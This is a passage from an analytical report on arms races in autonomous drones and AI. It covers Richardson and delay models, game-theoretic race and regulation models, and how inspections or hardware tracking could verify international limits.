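PRIM starts with a "box" that contains all 5,000 runs. It tries cutting a thin slice off one end of each input's range, such as the runs in which the hegemon reacts most slowly, and keeps the cut that most increases the share of races among the remaining runs. It repeats this many times. The edges of the final box define the rule, for example "both nations react within a year, and the rising nation overestimates the hegemon's fleet by at least 5 per cent".

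The analyst has to choose when to stop cutting, because a small box may contain almost nothing but races (high density, in PRIM's terms) yet leave most races outside it (low coverage). Wilmes got a poor trade-off, with coverage below 20 per cent at a density of 85 per cent. The rule she reports covers about 25 per cent of races. For races that only one nation drives, the density never got above 30 per cent, and she calls those results as good as a guess.

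Like that rule, her comparison of average inputs links races to shorter reaction times. She drew reaction times independently of the other inputs, so the link is probably a real effect within the model. Its size is less clear, because neither publication reports how many races would disappear if both nations took two years to react instead of eight months.

The two publications also disagree about which nation a mediator should slow down once the hegemon tries to hold its rival back. The thesis says the hegemon, while Wilmes and van Waas say the rising nation. The thesis's results support its own answer, since the races that remain under the combined denial strategy are those in which the hegemon reacts faster.

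In Richardson's equations, either nation can stabilize the race by lowering its reaction to the other, because halving *k* reduces the product *kl* as much as halving *l* does. But a nation that does this alone ends up slightly behind. If one of two nations at 10 lowers its reaction from 0.4 to 0.3, it settles at about 6.2 and its rival at 6.9. That is most of the reduction they would get if both did it, which seems a fairly good deal for a government that can tolerate being slightly behind.

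### When delay causes cycles

Other mathematicians have reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about slowness. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied what happens when governments act on old figures. Their basic version replaces *x* and *y* on the right-hand side with the arsenals as they were some time τ ago:

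d*x*/d*t* = *ky*(*t* − τ) − *ax*(*t* − τ) + *g*

The second equation changes in the same way. The delay therefore affects both the nation's fear of its rival and its restraint over its own arsenal. Restraint still has to outweigh fear (*ab* > *kl*), but that is no longer enough. The delay must also be shorter than

τ₋ = π[(*a* + *b*) − √((*a* + *b*)² − 4(*ab* − *kl*))] / [4(*ab* − *kl*)]

For two identical nations, this simplifies to π/(2(*a* + *k*)). The nations with *k* = 0.4 can tolerate a delay of about 1.75 years, and those with *k* = 0.3 about 1.96 years.

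Suppose the balance is 10 weapons each, but one nation has had 14 and the other 6 for some time. Both act on figures that are two years old. The first nation cuts its arsenal by 3.6 a year and the second adds 3.6, so after 13 months both have 10. Their figures still show 14 and 6, so they carry on for another 11 months, until the first has 6.8 and the second 13.2. The second nation's lead eventually peaks at 10.4, larger than the first nation's initial lead of 8. With figures only one year old, that lead would have peaked at about 3 and the swings would have died away.

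In this example the total number of weapons stays at 20. The nations take turns being ahead, and close to the threshold each full cycle lasts about four times the delay, or seven years. This could be dangerous, since a nation that is ahead but expects to fall behind may be tempted to attack before it loses its lead. The equations don't include war, so they can't show whether a nation would do so.

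Past the threshold, the outcome depends on how the nations react when the swings get large. Faria and Martynyuk show that if the nations' reactions level off in the right way, the arsenals settle into a regular cycle. Otherwise there is no stable cycle near the balance, and the swings can keep growing. A longer delay never restores the balance. Faria and Martynyuk also corrected an earlier result by Hill, which put the safe limit on the delay three times too high.

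They go too far when they conclude that beyond some reaction time "peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it". Their theorem is about whether arsenals settle at a constant level, and countries can be at peace while their arsenals rise and fall. They also didn't estimate the threshold for any real pair of countries. The figure of 1.75 years comes from made-up coefficients, so it can't be compared with how long a defence ministry takes to buy a drone.

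### Gentle responses and old information

The two findings are compatible because a government can be slow in different ways. It can respond gently to a rival's buildup, buying a few drones a year, or it can respond forcefully to a report that is two years out of date.

The threshold for identical nations, (*a* + *k*) × τ < 1.57, captures both effects, since the strength of the response multiplied by the age of the information has to stay below a fixed number. Stronger restraint also makes the balance more fragile if the information is old, because a government that cuts hard based on old figures can overshoot just as badly as one that builds hard. Doubling restraint (*a*) to 1 in the example with *k* = 0.4 lowers the arsenals from 10 to about 1.7, but shortens the longest safe delay from 1.75 years to 1.1.

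The effect of delay also depends on which information is old. If each nation knew its own arsenal immediately and only its information about the rival were late, the balance at *k* = 0.4 would stay stable however long the delay. The instability arises because nations are late to restrain themselves. This could easily happen in practice, such as when a government signs contracts for several years and discovers only later that it can't afford to run what it ordered.

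Wilmes lists the TNO model's reaction time as the "time to change desired margin of superiority". A separate input, never above nine months, sets how long a nation takes to notice its rival's drones. A slow nation therefore has fairly recent figures on its rival's fleet but takes longer to change the margin it wants. Its slowness is closer to a gentle response than to a response based on old information.

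A longer reaction time also makes a nation rely a little on outdated information, because until it finishes revising its margin, the old margin reflects how the two sides' weapons and personnel compared some time ago. Wilmes doesn't make clear whether the margin changes gradually or stays fixed and then jumps. In system dynamics, a "time to change" usually means gradual change, which would smooth out sudden scares.

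The label also appears in Kreutzer's diagram of the MIT model, beside two different margins. In one exercise, a country switches in year 30 from wanting parity to accepting 25 per cent less. The label there probably meant the date of the switch. Wilmes describes the label in her model as the time that passes before a nation responds, and a range of 0.7 to 2 years fits that meaning better. But if her code still uses the old meaning, the finding would only be that races are more common when the margins start to move in the first year rather than the second. This line of the model is worth checking before building on the result.

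The TNO model also seems to lack the delayed restraint that causes the cycles in Faria and Martynyuk's equations. Each nation counts its own drones, including those on order, without a delay, though it may miscount them. Defence spending still oscillates in some runs. Wilmes doesn't report whether this happens more often when nations react slowly, or when they are slow to notice each other's drones. To find out, a researcher could vary the time to notice from three months to five years, hold the reaction time fixed, and count the races and the cycles.

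Slow reactions might also only postpone a race. Halving every coefficient in the unstable pair with *k* = 0.6 makes both nations do everything at half speed. After 30 years each has about 35 weapons instead of 190, but restraint is still weaker than fear, so the arsenals keep growing without limit. The TNO model stops at year 30 and counts a race only if spending jumps within five years, so it could record this as a success. A mediator who delays a race has done something useful, but may need to use the extra time to settle the dispute or negotiate a limit.

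### Hotlines, notifications and pauses

Governments can already change how they react to each other through confidence-building measures. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines these as steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended wars. They usually involve transparency, notification or monitoring. The report's Cold War examples include the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how the American and Soviet navies should behave when they met. Wilmes and van Waas say their model leaves out such measures, so they inferred their advice to a third party from the reaction times rather than by simulating a policy.

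Of these measures, advance notification fits the equations best. If two governments told each other every year how many autonomous drones they planned to order, neither would have to wait for its spies to find out. Each could also correct its estimate of the other's fleet. In the example above, removing one nation's 25 per cent overestimate brings the arsenals down from 20 and 18 to 10 each. This assumes that both governments tell the truth and believe each other, which may require inspections.

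Numbers are easier to share than levels of autonomy, which outsiders can't see. CNAS warns that governments may find it harder to judge a rival's strength as military power depends more on software. It adds that this could instead become easier if AI makes intelligence agencies much better at collecting and analysing information.

A hotline lets leaders talk within minutes, which hardly matters for a purchase that takes years but could matter a great deal after an incident. CNAS points out that an autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer suit the situation, while a human officer might notice this and hold back. If an autonomous drone fired on a patrol boat, a call could let one government explain that it hadn't ordered the attack before the other retaliated. In Richardson's terms, the call would keep *g* and *h* from rising. It would do little about *k*, so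 it can't stabilise a rivalry in which each side's purchases already provoke larger ones.

Two governments could make their responses milder by agreeing to limit how much either raises its orders in a year, say to 5 per cent. A compulsory waiting period could backfire. If a defence ministry draws up an order, waits two years and then signs it unchanged, it is acting on two-year-old figures, which is likely to produce Faria and Martynyuk's cycles. A pause is safer if the ministry must check its rival's current fleet before signing and can reduce or cancel the order.

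Even accurate, up-to-date information can make a race worse. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states that can gain an advantage by cutting corners on the safety of a dangerous new military technology. They found that revealing rivals' capabilities gives states less reason to take chances if they turn out to be far apart, but more if they turn out to be close. Something similar could happen in the TNO model, where the hegemon starts buying heavily once it perceives that the rising nation is catching up in quality. With faster information, the hegemon would notice this sooner and might start buying earlier, unless the two governments had also agreed to respond more mildly.

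## When do penalties and agreements change what the racers choose?

The governments in Richardson's equations and in the TNO model react to each other by fixed rules, so they never decide whether keeping a treaty is worthwhile. Game theory models that decision. Each player's payoff depends on what both players do, and the modeller works out what a self-interested player would choose.

### Two dilemmas

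Suppose that states A and B must each decide whether to keep their weapons at autonomy level 5 (restrain) or go as far as the technology allows (race). Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is A's payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 5 rather than 4 if B holds back and 2 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. Promises don't help, because even a state that fully trusts its rival gains by cheating. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, describes a proposed limit on fully autonomous strike drones as a dilemma of this kind.

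An agreement therefore needs enforcement. A penalty of more than 1 for racing makes restraint the better choice against a rival that restrains, and a penalty of more than 2 makes it the better choice whatever the rival does. Retaliation can also enforce the agreement if the two states face the same decision every year. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year, but if its rival then races too, it loses 2 in every later year.

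A trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, can differ by a single number. Here racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because both states fear an accident:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now neither state wants to race if the other restrains, but each still wants to race if the other does. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* from restraint and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so it should restrain if *q* is above two-thirds. The agreement therefore depends mainly on each side's confidence that the other will restrain, which inspections can raise without any penalty.

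### Is the AI race a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would be a trust dilemma. They assume, as supporters of such a race do, that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Under those assumptions, even the leader is in danger. Its rival might attack its data centres before the project is finished. The leader might lose control of a system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces, or the few people controlling it might use it to overthrow their own government. A government that takes these dangers seriously would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone.

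Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it is far from perfect. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a one-in-eight chance that its rival will do the same.

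In a contrasting example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will race. It would prefer restraint only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back. This can still be a trust dilemma, but one that needs excellent verification. Knowing that a race is a trust dilemma is therefore not enough to determine how good the inspections must be.

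*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, and adds that deterrence could help by giving governments more time to cooperate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But this formula leaves out the possibility of a disaster, so its assumptions guarantee that racing is the best choice. The underlying disagreement is about how heavily governments weigh a future danger against an immediate loss of power. If one government dismisses the danger, it will want to race whatever its rival does, and the rival then has reason to race too.

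The case for a trust dilemma is weaker for drones. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is "unlikely to succeed" because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart, and they suggest leaving autonomous drones to separate agreements. A fleet at level 9 might hit the wrong targets or start a war by accident, but it is unlikely to overthrow the government that built it. Many governments would probably like to be the only one with such a fleet, which makes this race closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The best reason to see it as a trust dilemma instead is the risk of accidental war between nuclear powers.

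### How unsafe conduct spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers to dominate some field of AI, in which they copy one another's choices between caution and speed. SAFE players pay a cost *c* for precautions in each round and advance at speed 1. UNSAFE players skip the precautions and advance at a higher speed *s*, but they lose everything with probability *p*ᵣ. The first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, and players who finish together share it. In each round, the players also divide a small benefit *b* according to their speeds.

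In a typical simulation, 100 players compete in pairs. A player then compares its payoff with another player's, and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the more the other has earned. Occasionally, a player tries a strategy at random.

If the race is short and the prize is large, *b* and *c* hardly matter. These are the average payoffs per round, in units of *B*/2*W*:

| | Against SAFE | Against UNSAFE |
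|---|---|---|
| SAFE player gets | 1 | 0 |
| UNSAFE player gets | 2*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) | *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) |

Two SAFE players share the prize after *W* rounds and get 1 each. An UNSAFE player facing a SAFE one wins the whole prize, which is worth 2. It also finishes *s* times sooner and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p*ᵣ. Two UNSAFE players split the prize.

The players are better off if everyone is SAFE when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), or *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*. Imitation favours SAFE under a stricter condition, which is that SAFE must earn more against an even mix of the two types. This requires 1 + 0 > 2*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) + *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), or *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*). The two conditions create three regions. If UNSAFE players are 50 per cent faster (*s* = 1.5), the regions are:

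| Risk of a setback | Conduct that spreads | Conduct that is better for the players |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE |
| 33–78% | UNSAFE | SAFE |
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |

Only the middle region needs a regulator. It contains both dilemmas above, because an UNSAFE player gains by racing against a SAFE one only if 2*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) is above 1. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between 33 and 67 per cent, and a trust dilemma when it is higher. Between 67 and 78 per cent, a population of SAFE players would be fairly stable, but imitation more often leads to an UNSAFE population.

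With five racers instead of two, the middle region extends to 94 per cent, because one UNSAFE player can take the prize from everyone else.

In long races, the final prize is far away, so the benefits in each round matter more than they do in short races. So does the chance that others discover an UNSAFE player and reject its products. Players that start SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move also do better, because retaliation has time to work. Han and colleagues even found cases where players were more cautious than was good for them. A rivalry over drones resembles a long race more than a short one, because it has no finishing line and each year's fleet has some military value. But an army might keep using an unsafe drone even after others had discovered the problem.

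### Penalising everyone, or only those who break a promise

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added players that slow down any UNSAFE opponent but lose some of their own speed in doing so. This reduced unsafe conduct in the middle region, even when the punisher lost as much speed as its opponent. If the penalty is large enough to stop both players, SAFE prevails throughout the middle region because nobody can reach the prize by playing UNSAFE. Mutual denial in the TNO model, where neither nation can expand its budget, prevents races in much the same way.

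The same penalty does harm in the low-risk region. If it is strong and burdens the punisher little, it suppresses fast development that would have left the players better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards that speed up SAFE opponents avoid this problem, but they are usually less effective than penalties in the middle region. Players that give rewards also tend to die out, because others can accept rewards without giving any.

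A regulator could avoid over-regulation by penalising unsafe conduct only in the middle region, but it would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests a way around this requirement. Before the race, each player can offer to be SAFE, and the commitment takes effect only if both players agree. A player that refuses can be UNSAFE without a penalty, while one that commits and then cheats is punished by its opponent or an institution. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares penalising only broken commitments with penalising all unsafe conduct. Both reduce unsafe conduct in the middle region, but only penalising all unsafe conduct causes over-regulation, which occurs in the low-risk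 region.

This is because a player that is willing to commit is SAFE only towards others that commit, and UNSAFE towards everyone else. An UNSAFE player therefore has few chances to exploit a SAFE one, as long as cheating brings no gain. The choice is then mostly between a payoff of 1, if both players are SAFE, and *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), if both are UNSAFE. Players who choose the larger payoff also choose what is better for both of them, and no regulator has to estimate the risk.

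Whether a penalty stops a cheat from winning depends on how much it slows each player. In one scenario, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the honest player's from 1 to 0.7, so the honest player wins. In another, the honest player gives up all its speed to punish the cheat, who still finishes first. The model assumes that players notice cheating after one round, but inspectors of real weapons may not be able to detect it that quickly.

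A treaty on autonomy could copy this design by binding its members only in their dealings with each other. A state that stayed out would face no sanctions, but members could use fully autonomous weapons against it. Members would have to keep such weapons in reserve, though, which would make the limit harder to verify.

### Close races and hidden capabilities

Han's players mainly risk their own winnings. Two models of races between states include a disaster that harms both sides, and in each model more hostility means more risk. Their results seem to conflict on whether a close race is dangerous.

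In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states can cut corners on safety to perform better. A state's chance of winning depends on the difference in performance and on how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, for example, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88 per cent if decisiveness is 10. High decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then increases a state's chance of winning much more.

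The gap in capability between the states matters most when they know each other's capabilities and the better performer always wins. If two states are very hostile (0.9 out of a maximum of 1), a leader ahead by 0.45 in capability would choose a level of safety that gives it a 50 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If the two were equally capable, both would give up safety entirely.

Whether openness helps depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. A slight edge in drone autonomy probably wouldn't decide a war, so this model gives some support for openness about military autonomy.

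Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving they had them, and the United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper gives only one historical case for each combination of secrecy and closeness, so these examples do little to test its theory.

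In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), states can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. The lagging state waits if the states are only moderately hostile or if it is too weak to have much chance, and in those cases the risk rises if it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it takes a chance on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and catching up lowers the risk.

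The option to wait probably explains most of the difference between the two models. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose a level of safety once, so equal rivals have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. In the second model, a state that has caught up can use a less powerful version more safely, or wait for a better one. Armies can usually postpone fielding a weapon, at least in peacetime, so the second model fits drones better.

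This is a reason for caution about export limits. A ban that leaves a hostile rival slightly behind could make it more willing to field weapons it hasn't tested properly. Stafford and colleagues consider a similar case, in which one power leads in autonomous weapons and the other is tempted to take risks. They say outsiders could reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or the leader get further ahead, but they think it may be better to reduce hostility or persuade both sides not to field the weapons.

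They also find that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example with low hostility, both states always use their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, they switch to a safer version, but only once they are level. Lowering the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Similarly, a modest improvement in how well drones identify targets could lead an army to remove the operator too early.

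The newer models mostly concern general AI rather than weapons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players who learn to make AI safe at the same fixed rate, so it can't yet show what happens when one invests more in safety than the other.

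### From developers to states

Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, says the players in his race model could be companies or nations. But imitation makes more sense for 100 developers than for two great powers, which have few peers to copy. The 78 per cent boundary depends on imitation, so it probably doesn't apply to states. The boundaries at 33 and 67 per cent come from the payoffs alone and would still hold for two rivals, though applying them would require a way to measure a state's *s* and *p*ᵣ.

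In the low-risk region, fast development is better for the players, but the model counts only their winnings. An army that fields an unreliable drone may lose little when the drone hits the wrong target and kills civilians. If the model counted the civilians' losses, the region where speed is better for everyone would be smaller and might disappear.

Penalties are the hardest part of these simulations to apply to real states. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues suggest that the European Union or the United Nations could punish cheats. Either could perhaps penalise a company, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. In practice, great powers mainly fear punishment by their rivals.

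American chip controls resemble the penalty in these models, because they slow a rival's development at some cost to American companies. But they give China no reason to limit the autonomy of its weapons, because they apply whether or not it does. To enforce a treaty, the United States would have to relax some controls while China complied and restore them if it cheated. Even then the penalty might be too weak, since cutting off technology alone had little effect in the TNO model.

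A leader can also offer rewards. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It needs no outside enforcer, because each side loses something it values if the pact collapses. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is the right size. For drones, a hegemon might share navigation or medical AI with a rising nation that keeps its weapons at level 5, though it would have to choose technologies that don't also improve those weapons.

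## Can verification make a limit hold?

Both nations in the TNO model keep every treaty, and the players in Han's race games notice cheating after a single round. Real governments have to look for cheating, and they may miss it. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, show how often they need to find it for a limit to hold.

### How much detection is enough?

Suppose a state secretly breaks a limit. Compared with keeping the limit, it gains *G* if nobody finds out and loses *L* if its rival does. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, which is negative when *p* is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 4 and *L* = 6, inspectors need more than a 40 per cent chance of detecting cheating to deter it. The threshold rises to 80 per cent if *L* is only 1, for example because the rival would do little more than protest.

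Repeated inspections make detection more likely. A 10 per cent chance of detection each year becomes a 65 per cent chance over ten years, because the cheat has to escape ten times (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65). But if the secret programme gives the cheat a decisive lead after four years, the chance of detection before then is only 34 per cent, and cheating is worthwhile again. The fastest procurement in the TNO model takes two years, and inspectors would need a yearly detection chance of about 23 per cent to reach the threshold by then. Daley (2026) makes the same point about AI in *Proving the Negative*, arguing that an inspection system which discovers a forbidden model only after its developer has trained and copied it "provides information, not a warning".

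The 65 per cent figure assumes that the chance of detection each year is independent of earlier years. But a site that escapes the first inspection is probably well hidden and likely to escape the next one too. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 5 per cent of the time, and it loses the same 6 when accused, the threshold in the example rises from 40 to 43 per cent.

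### When inspectors are also spies

A state could prove its compliance by letting its rival's inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states hardly ever do this, even though both sides would save money by avoiding an arms race. They argue that the access inspectors need can also show a rival where to strike.

In their model, one state can arm and the other watches it. In each period, the first state can pay *k* for a chance λ of obtaining a new weapon, and the second detects the attempt with probability τ. If the period is short enough to ignore discounting, a deal without inspectors can work when

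[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λΔ − *k*

The right side is the expected benefit of cheating, where Δ is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than under punishment. The left side is the expected loss. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict, so it is the most that one can offer the other for complying. The cheating state loses this reward if it gets the weapon, because in the model everyone then knows, or if it fails and the other state notices the attempt.

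Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* = 10, Δ = 40, λ = 0.1 and *k* = 1. The deal then works if τ is at least 22 per cent. If satellites and spies provide only 10 per cent, the states need inspectors. Suppose inspectors raise τ to 50 per cent but also show the watching state where its rival is weak. If that state would then expect more from a war than from the deal, it would attack, so the rival will foresee this and refuse the inspectors. For some technologies, any inspection that reveals enough to make the deal work also reveals too much to be safe.

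Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no banned weapons to hide, because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Naval limits were easier to agree on then because spies could reliably count large warships. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Daley adds the example of the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish a test from an earthquake, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

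The trade-off depends partly on how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian use, since inspectors need more access when the two look alike. It also depends on integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, since inspectors who check a widely used technology see many unrelated secrets. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, with a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological agents in a factory full of trade secrets.

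Limits on drones are hard to verify because civilian models are easy to arm and armies use drones for scouting, supply and attack. Autonomy makes verification harder still, because inspectors would have to read a drone's code, and an enemy who knows how the drone recognises targets could learn to fool it.

New technology doesn't necessarily help verification. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. For example, Daley says an AI system might infer from records of chip use how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its computers are. He wants monitoring systems that let the inspected state check exactly what they have collected and passed on, but says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined government.

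### Finding hidden data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews proposals for international AI agreements, which mostly rely on controlling computing hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it one of the few stages of AI development that outsiders can see.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the training its developer reported, and that it passes the required tests. They also have to account for all activity in known data centres and make sure that there are no hidden ones. All four tasks have to succeed, because a cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations in known data centres but only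 20 per cent in hidden ones, a cheat will build a hidden one.

To avoid such gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, the six would have a 74 per cent chance between them. Independence is a strong assumption, because a government that intimidates its engineers could weaken both the whistleblower programmes and the interviews. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve several open problems, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

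Hidden sites are probably the weakest part of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most data centres with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. Smaller sites quickly become much harder to detect because their buildings and cooling equipment look more ordinary. If a state deliberately conceals its sites, even ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips are hard to rule out. The American export rule on overseas data centres starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s, far below what a satellite can reliably spot.

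The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open study of satellite images. Its software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which is very little data for setting a threshold. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Counting chips provides a separate check. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's about 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. If inspectors also followed every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

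Even perfect control of large data centres would miss some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, could be developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Many ideas that work at this scale fail at a larger one, so a secret programme would still need big experiments eventually. But better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result, which would gradually bring dangerous training runs below the size that inspectors can find.

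### Why an agreement may run out of time

An agreement can become harder to keep even if both states comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that stop improving their best AI but continue their safety research. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could restart.

Capability in the model runs from 0, where AI can do the work of machine learning engineers, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader is at *F* and the follower is behind it at *F*ᴮ, the follower's progress is

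d*F*ᴮ/d*t* = *a*e^(γ*t*) φ(*F*ᴮ)/φ(0) + δ(*F* − *F*ᴮ)

The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as computing power grows and as AI becomes more useful for research (measured by φ). Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The second term is diffusion, or what the follower learns from the leader, which closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month.

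Gan sets the other values so that the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed *a*, it would close a gap of size *D* in ln(1 + δ*D*/*a*)/δ months. Because computing power grows, the time also depends on when the follower starts. A secret programme launched on the first day of the pause takes 12 months to catch up, but one launched two years later takes 5.7 months. The leader has until the follower catches up to discover the programme and respond.

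Gan then asks whether both states would still want the agreement. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A state that cheats without being caught gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, the probability that they catch it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If they do, the other state restarts its own programme and both get 1. A state that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. By the inspection game's formula, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent, to deter cheating. This requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*.

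Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27*m*. The pause is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither state will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only if the time to respond is at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Months to respond | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after monitoring costs (racing pays 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
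| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9. This happens in month 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart, and in month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. After that, a cheat could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both states also commit to equally good safety research and let inspectors verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

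Rivals with equal computing power have less time. On the first day of an agreement, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could begin only if monitoring were cheaper. By comparison, Plan A, the proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan uses as his example, has the United States and China pause for five years.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. With the much higher risks of catastrophe from his own scenario, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't carry out its threat to restart. He also counts a state as beaten once its rival overtakes it, although in his simulation a leader that waits out the full 36 months after being overtaken still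 reaches the top level first. The monitoring cost covers only resources, so adding the risk of espionage would probably bring the dates forward. In the model, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to discourage cheating, but a state that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time.

The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates. The time to respond shrinks because computing power grows, so in this model an agreement that also froze each side's stock of chips would keep that time from shrinking further. Outside the model, better research methods could still shorten it.

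### Checking what a drone may decide

A large training run takes weeks or months and uses a building full of chips. A software update may change a drone's level, so an inspection of its code may soon be out of date. In Gan's formula, the monitoring needed is inversely proportional to the time available to respond. With the same payoffs, a change that gives the rival one day to respond would require 365 times as much monitoring as one that gives it a year.

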